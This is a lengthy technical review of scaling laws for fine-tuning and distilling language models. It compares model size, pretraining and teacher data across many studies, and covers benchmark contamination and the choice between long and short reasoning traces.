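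| Task | Cut from doubling the model | Cut from doubling the data | Data worth one model doubling | The same, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 30% | 10% | 11 times | 22 times |
| English to Chinese | 21% | 9% | 5 times | 5,400 times |
| Summarisation | 15% | 6% | 7 times | 13 times |

The last column is for LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the base model's parameters and training a small number of added ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 8,000 to 100,000 examples. With the original parameters frozen, the finetuned model depends more on what the base model learned in pretraining, and extra data helps less.

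The 5,400 figure is not a reliable estimate, because the data exponent in that case is only 0.025, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces enormous ratios that change greatly with rounding. The small exponent means that more data hardly helped LoRA on English-to-Chinese translation. Giving LoRA more parameters to train didn't help either, since the exponents for that were all below 0.01 and one was negative.

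The researchers also measured the effect of pretraining text by fine-tuning copies of the 1B model saved at different points in its pretraining. The exponents for pretraining tokens were 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11 for the three tasks. By the same arithmetic, doubling the pretraining text was worth as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2.3 to 2.6. This estimate is probably rougher than the ones for model size because, as the researchers acknowledge, unfinished models are an imperfect stand-in for models trained to completion on less text.

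### How far to trust the figure

The exchange rate of eleven is the least reliable of the three for full fine-tuning. The researchers measured perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to a reference text, rather than the quality of its translations. They also compared perplexity with an automatic score for translation quality. In most settings the two agreed closely, with correlations around −0.98 (negative because lower perplexity is better). But for full fine-tuning on English to German at different model sizes, the setting that produced the eleven, the correlation was only −0.18, so perplexity was a poor guide to translation quality there.

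The fit across model sizes uses four sizes, from 1B to 8B. The researchers held back the 16B model to test the prediction, which was far off in some cases, above all for English to Chinese with the parameter-efficient tuning methods. They attribute this partly to the small number of sizes and partly to an unstable pretraining run that left the 16B English–Chinese model worse than it should have been. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are right, the only test of the size exponent beyond 8B is a weak one.

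A deeper problem is that the constant exchange rate is built into the formula. Because $N^{\alpha}$ and $D^{\beta}$ are multiplied together, a doubling of the model is worth the same multiple of data whether the developer has a thousand examples or a billion. The researchers also tried a formula in which the two terms are added, as is usual for pretraining:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

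In the added version, there is no fixed exchange rate between model size and data. Once the data term is small, more data cannot make up for a model that is too small. The multiplied version predicted the held-out results better on average for translation, but the added version was very slightly ahead across model sizes on summarisation (an average error of 0.013 against 0.014). The evidence doesn't settle which version is right.

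Finally, the examples were existing translations and news summaries. Both tasks are narrow, and the input largely determines the output. Zhang and colleagues say that results might differ for open-ended writing.

Despite these reservations, the exponents help explain the Berkeley result. That experiment multiplied its imitation data by 500, while the step from LLaMA 7B to 13B multiplied the parameters by less than two. Under any of the three pairs of exponents for full fine-tuning, the extra data should have helped much more, cutting reducible loss by roughly 40% to 60%, against 14% to 28% for the larger model. On the benchmarks, however, the larger model helped more. Low returns to fine-tuning data in general therefore can't explain the flat curves. A mismatch between the conversations and the tests is a much more plausible explanation.

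### Pretraining as data already learned

A simple power law in the data has an awkward feature: with no fine-tuning data at all, it predicts an infinite loss. That is absurd for a model that has already read a large part of the web. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fixed this with one extra term. For a given base model, their law is

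$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The new term, $D_l$, is the "pre-learned data size". It represents pretraining as if it had already supplied some examples of the task. With no fine-tuning data, the loss is $B/D_l + E$, which is the base model's starting loss. When $D^{\beta}$ equals $D_l$, the reducible loss has halved, so that value of $D$ is in a sense the amount of fine-tuning data that pretraining was worth.

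The researchers fitted this law to 30 models, from under 100 million to nearly 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on between 200 and 1.6 million examples. The tasks were English-to-Chinese translation, writing headlines for news text, and FLAN, a large mixture of language tasks. The average error of the fit was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older type of law, which has the same number of fitted constants.

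The law also describes a pattern that the older one can't, in which loss on a plot with logarithmic axes falls slowly at first, then more steeply, and then along the straight line of a power law. For example, increasing the FLAN data for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 200 to 6,400 examples lowered its loss by 13%, from 4.39 to 3.83. The next 32-fold increase, to 204,800 examples, lowered it by 36%, to 2.45. Someone who had stopped at 6,400 examples would have wrongly concluded that more data barely helps.

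An early slow phase before larger gains doesn't explain the flat Berkeley curves very well. Lin and colleagues found that stronger base models pass through this phase earlier. For their largest model, OPT-6.7B, the older law fits FLAN about as well as the new one, so there was hardly any slow phase. LLaMA 13B was stronger still, so its slow phase was probably at least as short.

The rectified law has a consequence for the exchange rate. Suppose two base models differ only in $D_l$. They reach the same loss when $D_l + D^{\beta}$ is the same for both, which means the better one has a fixed head start. A fixed head start is worth a great deal to someone with 200 examples and very little to someone with a million. The multiple should therefore fall as the data grows, and it does. The table compares the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, which differ twelvefold in size but had the same pretraining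 text, interpolating between the data sizes that Lin and colleagues tested on FLAN:

| Examples given to GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Its test loss | Examples GPT-2 (124M) needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.31 | 23,500 | 117 |
| 1,600 | 3.06 | 43,000 | 27 |
| 12,800 | 2.77 | 84,000 | 6.5 |
| 102,400 | 2.27 | 333,000 | 3.2 |
| 409,600 | 1.88 | 1,190,000 | 2.9 |

With plenty of data, using a model twelve times the size helped only about as much as having three times the examples. Zhang and colleagues' exponents imply a figure of at least several hundred times, so the two results can't both hold in general. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of pretraining text may have been too little for the larger version to become much better than the smaller one. For English-to-Chinese translation, GPT-2 XL's advantage was down to 1.1 times at 102,400 examples, which makes sense for models pretrained on English.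 Size seems to be worth a lot of data only when the larger model has learned something useful for the task during pretraining.

Lin and colleagues also report that size alone is a poor guide for choosing between unrelated models. Across all 30 models, the correlation between the logarithm of the parameter count and performance after full fine-tuning was 0.36 on translation and slightly negative on the other two tasks. Some smaller models overtook larger ones with more data. On FLAN, LaMini-GPT, with 124 million parameters, started far behind a Cerebras-GPT model twice its size and passed it at around 200,000 examples.

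Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, found that their curves never crossed. But they stopped at about 10,000 examples, and under the rectified law we would expect few crossings by that point.

I would discount the correlations somewhat, though, and this is where the details of the comparison matter.

Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and the 30 models do this in several ways. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, ended with a far lower loss on Chinese than OPT-6.7B, probably because T5's vocabulary lacks most Chinese characters, so its tokenizer replaces them with a single symbol that is easy to predict. Within the OPT family, the 6.7B model did worse than the 1.3B model on FLAN, which looks more like the result of bad tuning than an effect of size.

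### Fits on a teacher's answers

Two later papers cover this question for imitation data. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, used one model to write maths questions based on web documents and another, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, to answer them. They trained Llama base models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. That is 30 times as many tokens as in the largest Berkeley dataset, but all of them are about maths.

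The test was MATH, a benchmark of problems from many areas of mathematics at five levels of difficulty:

| Student | 3.2 million examples | 7.4 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 32.9% | 37.4% |
| 3B | 54.3% | 60.0% |
| 8B | 66.1% | 71.3% |

More than doubling the data added about 5 points at every size. Moving from 3B to 8B added 11 or 12, and the 8B student with the smaller dataset beat the 3B student with the larger one. The base model therefore mattered more, though more data still helped considerably. With enough targeted imitation data, the 8B student also outscored Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model about nine times its size, which scored 66.1%.

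The rectified law fitted these results well, but the version without a term for pre-learned data did not. For the 3B and 8B models, Qin and colleagues fitted the curve to the smaller datasets and correctly predicted the error rate at 7.4 million examples.

They then extended the curves much further. On their projections, the 3B model would need roughly 29 billion tokens to reach the 71.3% that the 8B model reached with 4.5 billion, about 6.5 times as many. To match the 8B model at 50 billion tokens, it would need only about three times as many. The ratio falls with more data, as it did for GPT-2. But by a trillion tokens, the projections put the 3B model ahead of the 8B model, 83.1% to 82.6%, which is hard to believe of two models from closely related families. A trillion tokens is more than 200 times the largest dataset they trained on, and small errors in the fitted limits would be enough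 to reverse the models' order.

The other paper, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), covers a much narrower task. Ghita, Desai and Boier, all at NVIDIA, wanted a small model that sorts financial headlines into 35 types of event. They made the students by pruning the teacher, Qwen3-32B, which means cutting out layers and reducing its width, and then trained them on the teacher's outputs. Despite the title, the paper reports its results as curves and tables, without fitted exponents like those above.

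In their most gradual schedule they pruned and retrained four times, doubling the training data at each step:

| Student size, as a share of the teacher | Training examples in that step | Headline score (Macro F1) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25,000 | 0.77 | 76 |
| 58% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 62 |
| 37% | 100,000 | 0.62 | 41 |
| 16% | 200,000 | 0.78 | 27 |

Macro F1 averages performance over the 35 classes, and a perfect score is 1. The third step was unstable, with large differences between runs. Otherwise macro F1 hardly changed, while MMLU fell almost to 25, the score expected from guessing. For this one task, eight times the data in the final step, plus the training in the earlier steps, made up for the student being a fifth of the size, but it made up for none of the loss in general knowledge. The number of pruning steps made little difference to that loss. A single exchange rate between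 model size and data therefore can't describe both columns.

Size still mattered somewhat on the headlines. The unpruned teacher, trained in the same way on 200,000 examples, scored 0.85. The score measures agreement with the teacher's original answers, and it was below 1 because any training changes a model's answers slightly.

This recipe used the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as its reasoning traces, so it can't be used to copy a closed model. Ghita and colleagues also tried methods that need only the teacher's text, using LoRA. Smaller students trained on labels alone did worse, scoring 0.70 at 37% of the teacher's size and 0.52 at 16%. A student half the teacher's size, trained on both labels and reasoning traces, reached its best accuracy, 83%, at 25,000 to 50,000 examples and then stayed near 82% up to 400,000. Zhang and colleagues' very low data exponents for LoRA also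 suggest that adding data helps little with this method. Ghita and colleagues tested only one teacher and one classification task with short inputs, so their results may not carry over to tasks that require long answers.

### What each option costs

An exchange rate is only useful next to a price. Lin and colleagues use a standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

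$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is now the number of training tokens. Take the LLaMA models in the Berkeley experiment, rounding their pretraining to a trillion tokens:

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining 7B parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Pretraining 13B parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning 13B parameters on 150 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

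Pretraining the 13B model takes 3.6 × 10²² more operations than pretraining the 7B model. That difference is about 3,000 times the number of operations needed to fine-tune the 13B model on the largest Berkeley dataset.

For a company that has to pay for its own pretraining, more data therefore looks cheaper than a larger base model, at least on a narrow task. With the English-to-German exponents, moving from 7B to 13B has about the same effect as using 8.5 times as much data. Fine-tuning the 7B model on 8.5 times as many tokens would take around 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, several hundred times fewer than the extra pretraining. The teacher's answers add comparatively little to the cost. Alpaca's 52,000 answers cost less than $500.

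For someone who downloads the base model, however, the larger one is well worth using. Meta has already paid for the pretraining, and fine-tuning 13B parameters instead of 7B takes only 1.9 times the computation. The benefit is equivalent to having 8.5 times the data, or 4.5 times at the lowest of the three exchange rates. Most builders of imitation models were in this position in 2023, so they had good reason to start with the best base model they could run.

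The larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it. Generating a token takes roughly $2N$ operations, a third of what training on one takes, so the 13B model needs about 12 billion more operations per token than the 7B model. After about a billion generated tokens, these extra operations outnumber those in the whole fine-tuning run. A billion tokens is about 2.7 million answers at the ShareGPT average of 358 tokens each, which a popular service could easily produce in a week. Such a service may do better to collect more data for one narrow task and keep the model small, as NVIDIA's researchers did with their headlines.

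## What makes one base model better than another

The formulas in the previous section mostly use parameter count to measure a base model, but Lin and colleagues found that it is a poor guide for choosing between unrelated models. Researchers can find out what else matters by training different students on the same imitation data. In the experiments so far, what a student learned in pretraining has often mattered more than its size, although some of the mathematics benchmarks behind that result are unreliable.

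### One teacher, six students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, along with six smaller models trained to imitate it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated about 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned four Qwen models, made by Alibaba, and two Llama models on them. Each smaller model went through the data two or three times. The training recipe was much the same for all six, except that the learning rate varied fivefold.

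| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 itself (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The AIME benchmark combines the year's two exams, for a total of 30 questions, and each score averages 64 attempts at every question.

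Within the Qwen family, larger students did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. On AIME, going from 1.5B to 7B added 27 points, going from 7B to 14B added 14, and going from 14B to 32B added only 3. Some of this slowdown must come from the students getting close to R1's own score. The two smallest Qwen students also started from bases with extra mathematics training, so the students differ in more than size.

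Size predicts much less across families. The 14B Qwen student matched the 70B Llama student on AIME. The 32B Qwen student beat the same Llama by 2.6 points, but that is less than one question on a 30-question test, and the Llama led by 3 points in science. The 7B Qwen student beat the 8B Llama by 5 points on AIME, tied with it in science and trailed by 2 points in programming. We would expect this pattern if Qwen2.5-Math's advantage were limited to maths, the subject it had specialised in.

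Models about the size of the 70B Llama student can score higher than it did. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports AIME scores of 75.8% for a 32B student and 79.2% for a 72B student, both trained on a different set of reasoning traces. But the 32B student was ahead by about half a point on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

The teacher's data also matters. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, 26 points below the same base model trained on R1's traces.

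### Two generations of the same size

Comparing two models with the same architecture and parameter count isolates pretraining more cleanly. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen1.5 32B with its successor, Qwen2.5 32B, which had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. After both were fine-tuned on the same 817 carefully chosen maths problems with detailed solutions, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and the newer one 57.1%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, they scored 60.4% and 94.8%.

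Part of that difference existed before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 started at 79.4% on MATH-500, well above where Qwen1.5 finished. AIME is more informative, because Qwen2.5 started at only 16.5% and gained 40.6 points from the 817 examples. Qwen1.5 ended at 10.0%, so it gained at most 10 points. In the Berkeley experiment, a better base raised the starting score on Natural Questions but didn't make broad imitation any more effective. On AIME, the better base also gained at least four times as many points from the same examples.

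The data mattered too, and a bad choice could cancel out the benefit of better pretraining. After training on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from another dataset, NuminaMath, Qwen2.5 scored only 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH-500, slightly below Qwen1.5 trained on the 817 examples. Other changes to the data had smaller effects. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems, training on the best grade led to scores about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 higher on MATH-500 than training on the worst, compared with gains of 47 and 34 from switching from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 scored 50.2% on AIME after training on 114,000 reasoning traces from OpenThoughts, less than it scored after training on the 817 examples.

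The comparison has two weaknesses. Both students had already been instruction-tuned, so part of the newer one's lead may come from better fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Ye and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 32B, and variants they trained from it, to write some of the candidate solutions, alongside R1 and human experts, so some of the 817 solutions may have suited Qwen2.5 unusually well. This is unlikely to explain most of the 47-point gap, but it could explain some of it.

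### Pretraining loss as a measure of quality

If parameter count is a poor measure of quality, a developer needs a better one. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, proposed the average loss per token that a model reaches by the end of pretraining, where lower is better. They fine-tuned five base models on GSM8K's training problems, with these results:

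| Base model | Pretraining loss | GSM8K, eight examples in the prompt | GSM8K, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.80 | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1.75 | 14.6% | 41.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.73 | 17.8% | 43.0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 1.68 | 28.7% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.62 | 35.6% | 54.6% |

Accuracy after fine-tuning rises in step with the fall in a base model's loss, while parameter count is a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gaps between models. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 7B was 1.4 points behind a model almost twice its size and 5.7 points ahead of its predecessor of the same size. Yuan and colleagues treat LLaMA-2 as roughly the original LLaMA with longer training, which would make the 5.7-point lead an effect of more pretraining.

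A small improvement in loss, from 1.80 to 1.62, went with 19 more points on GSM8K. A loss of 1.80 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 16.5%, and a loss of 1.62 means about 19.8%.

Yuan and colleagues caution that the losses aren't strictly comparable, because the models were pretrained on different texts and split text into tokens differently, and they advise against fitting a regression to the losses. An average over all kinds of text also can't show that a model is strong in one subject. Two base models with equal loss could differ greatly in how well they learn mathematics if one had been pretrained on much more of it. Loss on text from the target subject would probably be a better predictor.

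Yuan and colleagues also found that better bases gained less from fine-tuning. Compared with putting eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning added 25 points for LLaMA 7B and 19 for LLaMA 33B. LIMO suggests the opposite, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gained more points from the same data. Different baselines may explain the disagreement. With eight worked examples in the prompt, a strong base can already solve many arithmetic problems, so fine-tuning has less to add. The models in the other two studies had no examples in their prompts.

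### Contaminated benchmarks

A base model may also look better because its pretraining text included the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and the evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5, the model family from which LIMO and four of DeepSeek's six students were built.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a benchmark question and let them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5 7B completed the question exactly as MATH-500 has it, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. This table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%:

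| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier contest than AIME) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop to zero on tests newer than the models is hard to explain except by memorisation. General skill at finishing truncated questions does not explain Qwen's results. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) ran a similar test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and found that Qwen2.5 32B reproduced 23.1% of the endings, while a much smaller Llama model reproduced 19.9%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorised maths questions in the later Qwen3 8B, but not in Llama or in OLMo, a fully open family.

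Memorised answers can also make useless training look useful. Wu and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that reinforcement learning with random rewards raises Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500. But on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. Imitation data could have the same effect by teaching a contaminated student to write in a way that brings out the memorised answer.

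Contamination undermines some of the comparisons above. DeepSeek filtered its own data to remove passages that overlapped with the benchmarks, and took its maths fine-tuning problems only from contests before 2023. But it couldn't clean the text on which Alibaba and Meta had pretrained the base models. Its 7B student started from the model that could reproduce the ends of six AIME 2024 questions, and it beat the Llama student by about one and a half questions, a lead that contamination alone could explain.

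Models score lower on newer tests. *MathArena* (2025) found that many models did better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, often by 10% to 20%. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested DeepSeek's Qwen students on both years with various random seeds. With two of the seeds, the 32B student scored 70.0% and 75.0% on the 2024 contest but only 50.8% and 50.4% on the 2025 one. R1, which DeepSeek tested on half of the 2025 questions, fell by only 5 points. AIME scores are also noisy. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, changing only the seed moved the 1.5B student's 2024 score between 18.3% and 36.7%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

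Still, contamination can't explain all of Qwen's advantage. Scoring about 50% on a contest held after the base model's release takes real mathematical ability. LIMO's 817 examples included no Chinese problems, yet they raised Qwen2.5's score on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition from 27.3% to 75.4%. Ye and colleagues built that test from recent exam questions to reduce contamination, and the gain was even larger than on AIME. Wu and colleagues, who make the case for contamination, also concluded from their fresh arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 is probably stronger at mathematics than Llama 3.1. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found models that did well on two sets of reasoning problems with no sign of contamination, which supports its argument that a model can be good at a task without memorising the test.

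Llama may also have been trained on benchmark questions. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a different method, which flags a question as memorised if the model assigns it a lower probability after seeing other questions from the same benchmark. It flagged 51.2% of MATH for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 45.9% for Qwen3 4B, compared with 14.9% for an older model. The DeepSeek and LIMO experiments used other models, but the result makes it risky to treat Llama as an uncontaminated control.

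"Contamination" can mean pretraining on the test questions themselves or on thousands of similar problems, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the two. Pretraining on the test questions makes the measurement wrong. Pretraining on similar problems may make a benchmark a worse test of reasoning, but it is an advantage in a base model, at least on problems of that kind. Such practice is probably much of the reason Qwen2.5 is a good student model for mathematics.

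### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

So far the teacher's data have been the same for every student. But data that suit one student may not suit another. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to MATH's 7,500 training problems. They compared long traces, full of checking and backtracking, from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5 32B. Separately, they compared solutions from a 72B teacher with solutions from a 3B one. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

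| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
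| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues put the threshold at 3B for large teachers too, but their results suggest a lower one, since both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher. Some of the gaps also depend heavily on a few questions. For Qwen2.5 3B, two AIME questions account for over 40% of the difference between long and short traces.

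Small students sometimes failed to stop generating. In one example from the paper, a small model trained on long traces kept repeating the same reasoning and never finished, while one trained on short traces gave a wrong answer. Training on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones worked better than training on either alone, raising Qwen2.5 3B's score to 45.9. It also cut the average answer from about 3,400 tokens to 1,250.

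Li and colleagues suspect that the small students lack knowledge of the subject. In their comparison, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B had a much smaller disadvantage on long traces than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. DeepSeek's smallest student fits this explanation. It also started from a 1.5B maths model, and it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on R1's long traces. However, it had about a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues used, so data volume may have helped as much as knowledge did.

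Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 students and again found that short traces worked better at 1.5B and 3B and long ones slightly better at 7B. They also measured the gradients, the parameter changes each training example produces. Long traces produced larger changes than short ones at every size, and the difference grew with student size. From 3B upwards, the changes were also concentrated in fewer directions. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that a larger student can turn a long trace into a coherent update. That is plausible, but the measurements don't show that the concentration causes the better scores.

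They then made a range of teachers by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned one:

$$\Theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\Theta_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Each $\Theta$ is a full set of parameters, and $\lambda$ runs from 0, the pure reasoning model, to 1, the ordinary one. The traces gradually get shorter as $\lambda$ increases. Both original models belong to the Qwen2.5 32B family, so the teachers differ mainly in reasoning style rather than knowledge. The best teacher for 3B students usually had an intermediate $\lambda$.

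The right mixture varies from student to student, so Lan and colleagues choose traces for each one. They discard traces with wrong answers and calculate how surprising each token in the rest is to the student, measured as $-\log p_\theta$, the quantity that the imitation loss adds up. Their score favours traces that are surprising enough to teach the student something but close to what it would already write. Students trained on the selected traces did consistently better than those trained on long traces directly.

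Some recent evidence favours full traces over shorter ones. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two teachers and had other models rewrite them at 9% to 21% of their original length. Students trained on the full traces were more accurate at every size, even 0.8B, where the smallest gaps were about 2 points. The study used far more examples than Li and colleagues did, and tested science, medicine and common sense as well as maths. Rewriting a long trace may also lose steps that a model would include if it wrote a short solution from scratch. The 3B threshold therefore may not hold beyond the 7,500 maths problems used to find it.

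The choice of teacher mattered too. These are the accuracies after full fine-tuning on uncompressed traces:

| Student | Teacher: Qwen3.5 397B | Teacher: gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 84.4% |

Every student did at least as well with gpt-oss-120B as with the other teacher, which has more than three times as many parameters, and gpt-oss-120B helped the two weakest students most. The two teachers were about equally accurate on the training questions, but gpt-oss-120B wrote traces roughly half as long. Students of the other teacher more often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which probably explains part of the difference.

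Lambert describes the same problem in practice in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. OpenThoughts and OLMo, the leading open projects for reasoning data, have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Lambert gives no measurements, and makes the point while arguing that Chinese developers depend less on the best American models than people assume. The observation is still consistent with the results from Griot and colleagues, and it means developers can't choose a teacher by its benchmark scores alone.

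### What "capacity" should mean

Li and colleagues attribute their results to the limited learning capacity of small models. If capacity means parameter count, this doesn't fit their own table, where Qwen2.5 3B outscored Llama 3.1 8B by 40.3 to 35.2 after training on the same long traces. Parameter count doesn't explain DeepSeek's results either, since a 7B model could make use of long reasoning given enough mathematics in its earlier training. In early trials of reinforcement learning, the company's 7B model failed to improve on AIME and repeated itself as its answers got longer, so the researchers recommended larger models. But when they later trained Qwen2-Math 7B in a similar way, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

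With enough fine-tuning data, a base model's size may predict performance better than its pretraining loss does. Yuan and colleagues inferred this after having their fine-tuned models write many new solutions to the GSM8K training problems, keeping the correct ones that used different calculations, and training the base models on the pooled set. The gap between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B shrank from 5.7 points to 1.0, and the gap between the two 13B models shrank from 7.0 to 3.3. Their evidence is modest, because the gaps between sizes also shrank, from 7 or 8 points to between 3 and 5. But it is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results, in which a better base model's advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data grew.

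Capacity is therefore best defined as how much a particular student can gain on a particular task from a given kind and amount of data. Parameter count probably limits how well the student can learn the task, while pretraining in the subject determines how many examples it needs to reach that limit. A developer can estimate capacity by fine-tuning each candidate on a sample of the teacher's traces and testing it on problems written after the base model's release. The sample shouldn't be too small, because some of the models Lin and colleagues tested overtook others only after hundreds of thousands of examples.

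## What each imitation example contains

Counting examples gives a one-word answer the same weight as ten pages of working. Counting tokens is fairer, but it doesn't separate text that teaches a method from text that a student model can only memorise. Several research groups have kept the student fixed, and often the questions too, while varying what the teacher model wrote. Some of the resulting differences in student performance are larger than the gain from ten times as much data.

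### One problem written three ways

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a grade-school problem about a plane with 12 rows of eight seats, where passengers may use only three-quarters of the seats in each row. The task is to find how many seats stay empty, and the answer is 24.

Suppose the teacher's answer is just "24". The loss then has only one important term. If the student gives "24" a probability of 0.05, that term is about 3.0, and training pushes the probability up. The student has to either do all the arithmetic inside the network before it writes anything or memorise that this question goes with this number. Memorising lowers the training loss just as well as calculating.

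Now suppose the teacher explains briefly that there are 12 × 8 = 96 seats and a quarter of them stay empty, so the answer is 96 ÷ 4 = 24. Writing $s$ for the steps and $a$ for the final answer, the loss on this example splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(s, a \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(s \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid x, s)$$

Once "96 ÷ 4" is written, the final answer is easy to predict, and a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the loss. Most of the loss now comes from the steps where the student must choose to multiply rows by seats and then to take one quarter instead of three quarters. If it gives the right continuations probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, they add 0.9 and 1.2. (These probabilities are made up for illustration.) Learning to make such choices helps with thousands of other problems, while memorising "24" does not.

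The full reasoning trace in the paper comes from DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. It restates the question, calculates 12 × 8 as 80 + 16 = 96, finds six usable seats per row and 72 on the plane, and subtracts 72 from 96 to get 24. It then gets 24 again by taking a quarter of 96, and rechecks every figure. It stops partway through a summary, presumably because it reached the experiment's limit of 1,024 tokens.

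The loss on this trace has around a thousand terms. Some reward the model for splitting a hard multiplication into easy ones, or for checking a result a second way. Many others reward it for writing "Hmm, okay" or restating the question again. The loss gives no extra weight to the useful tokens, so a longer example isn't necessarily better.

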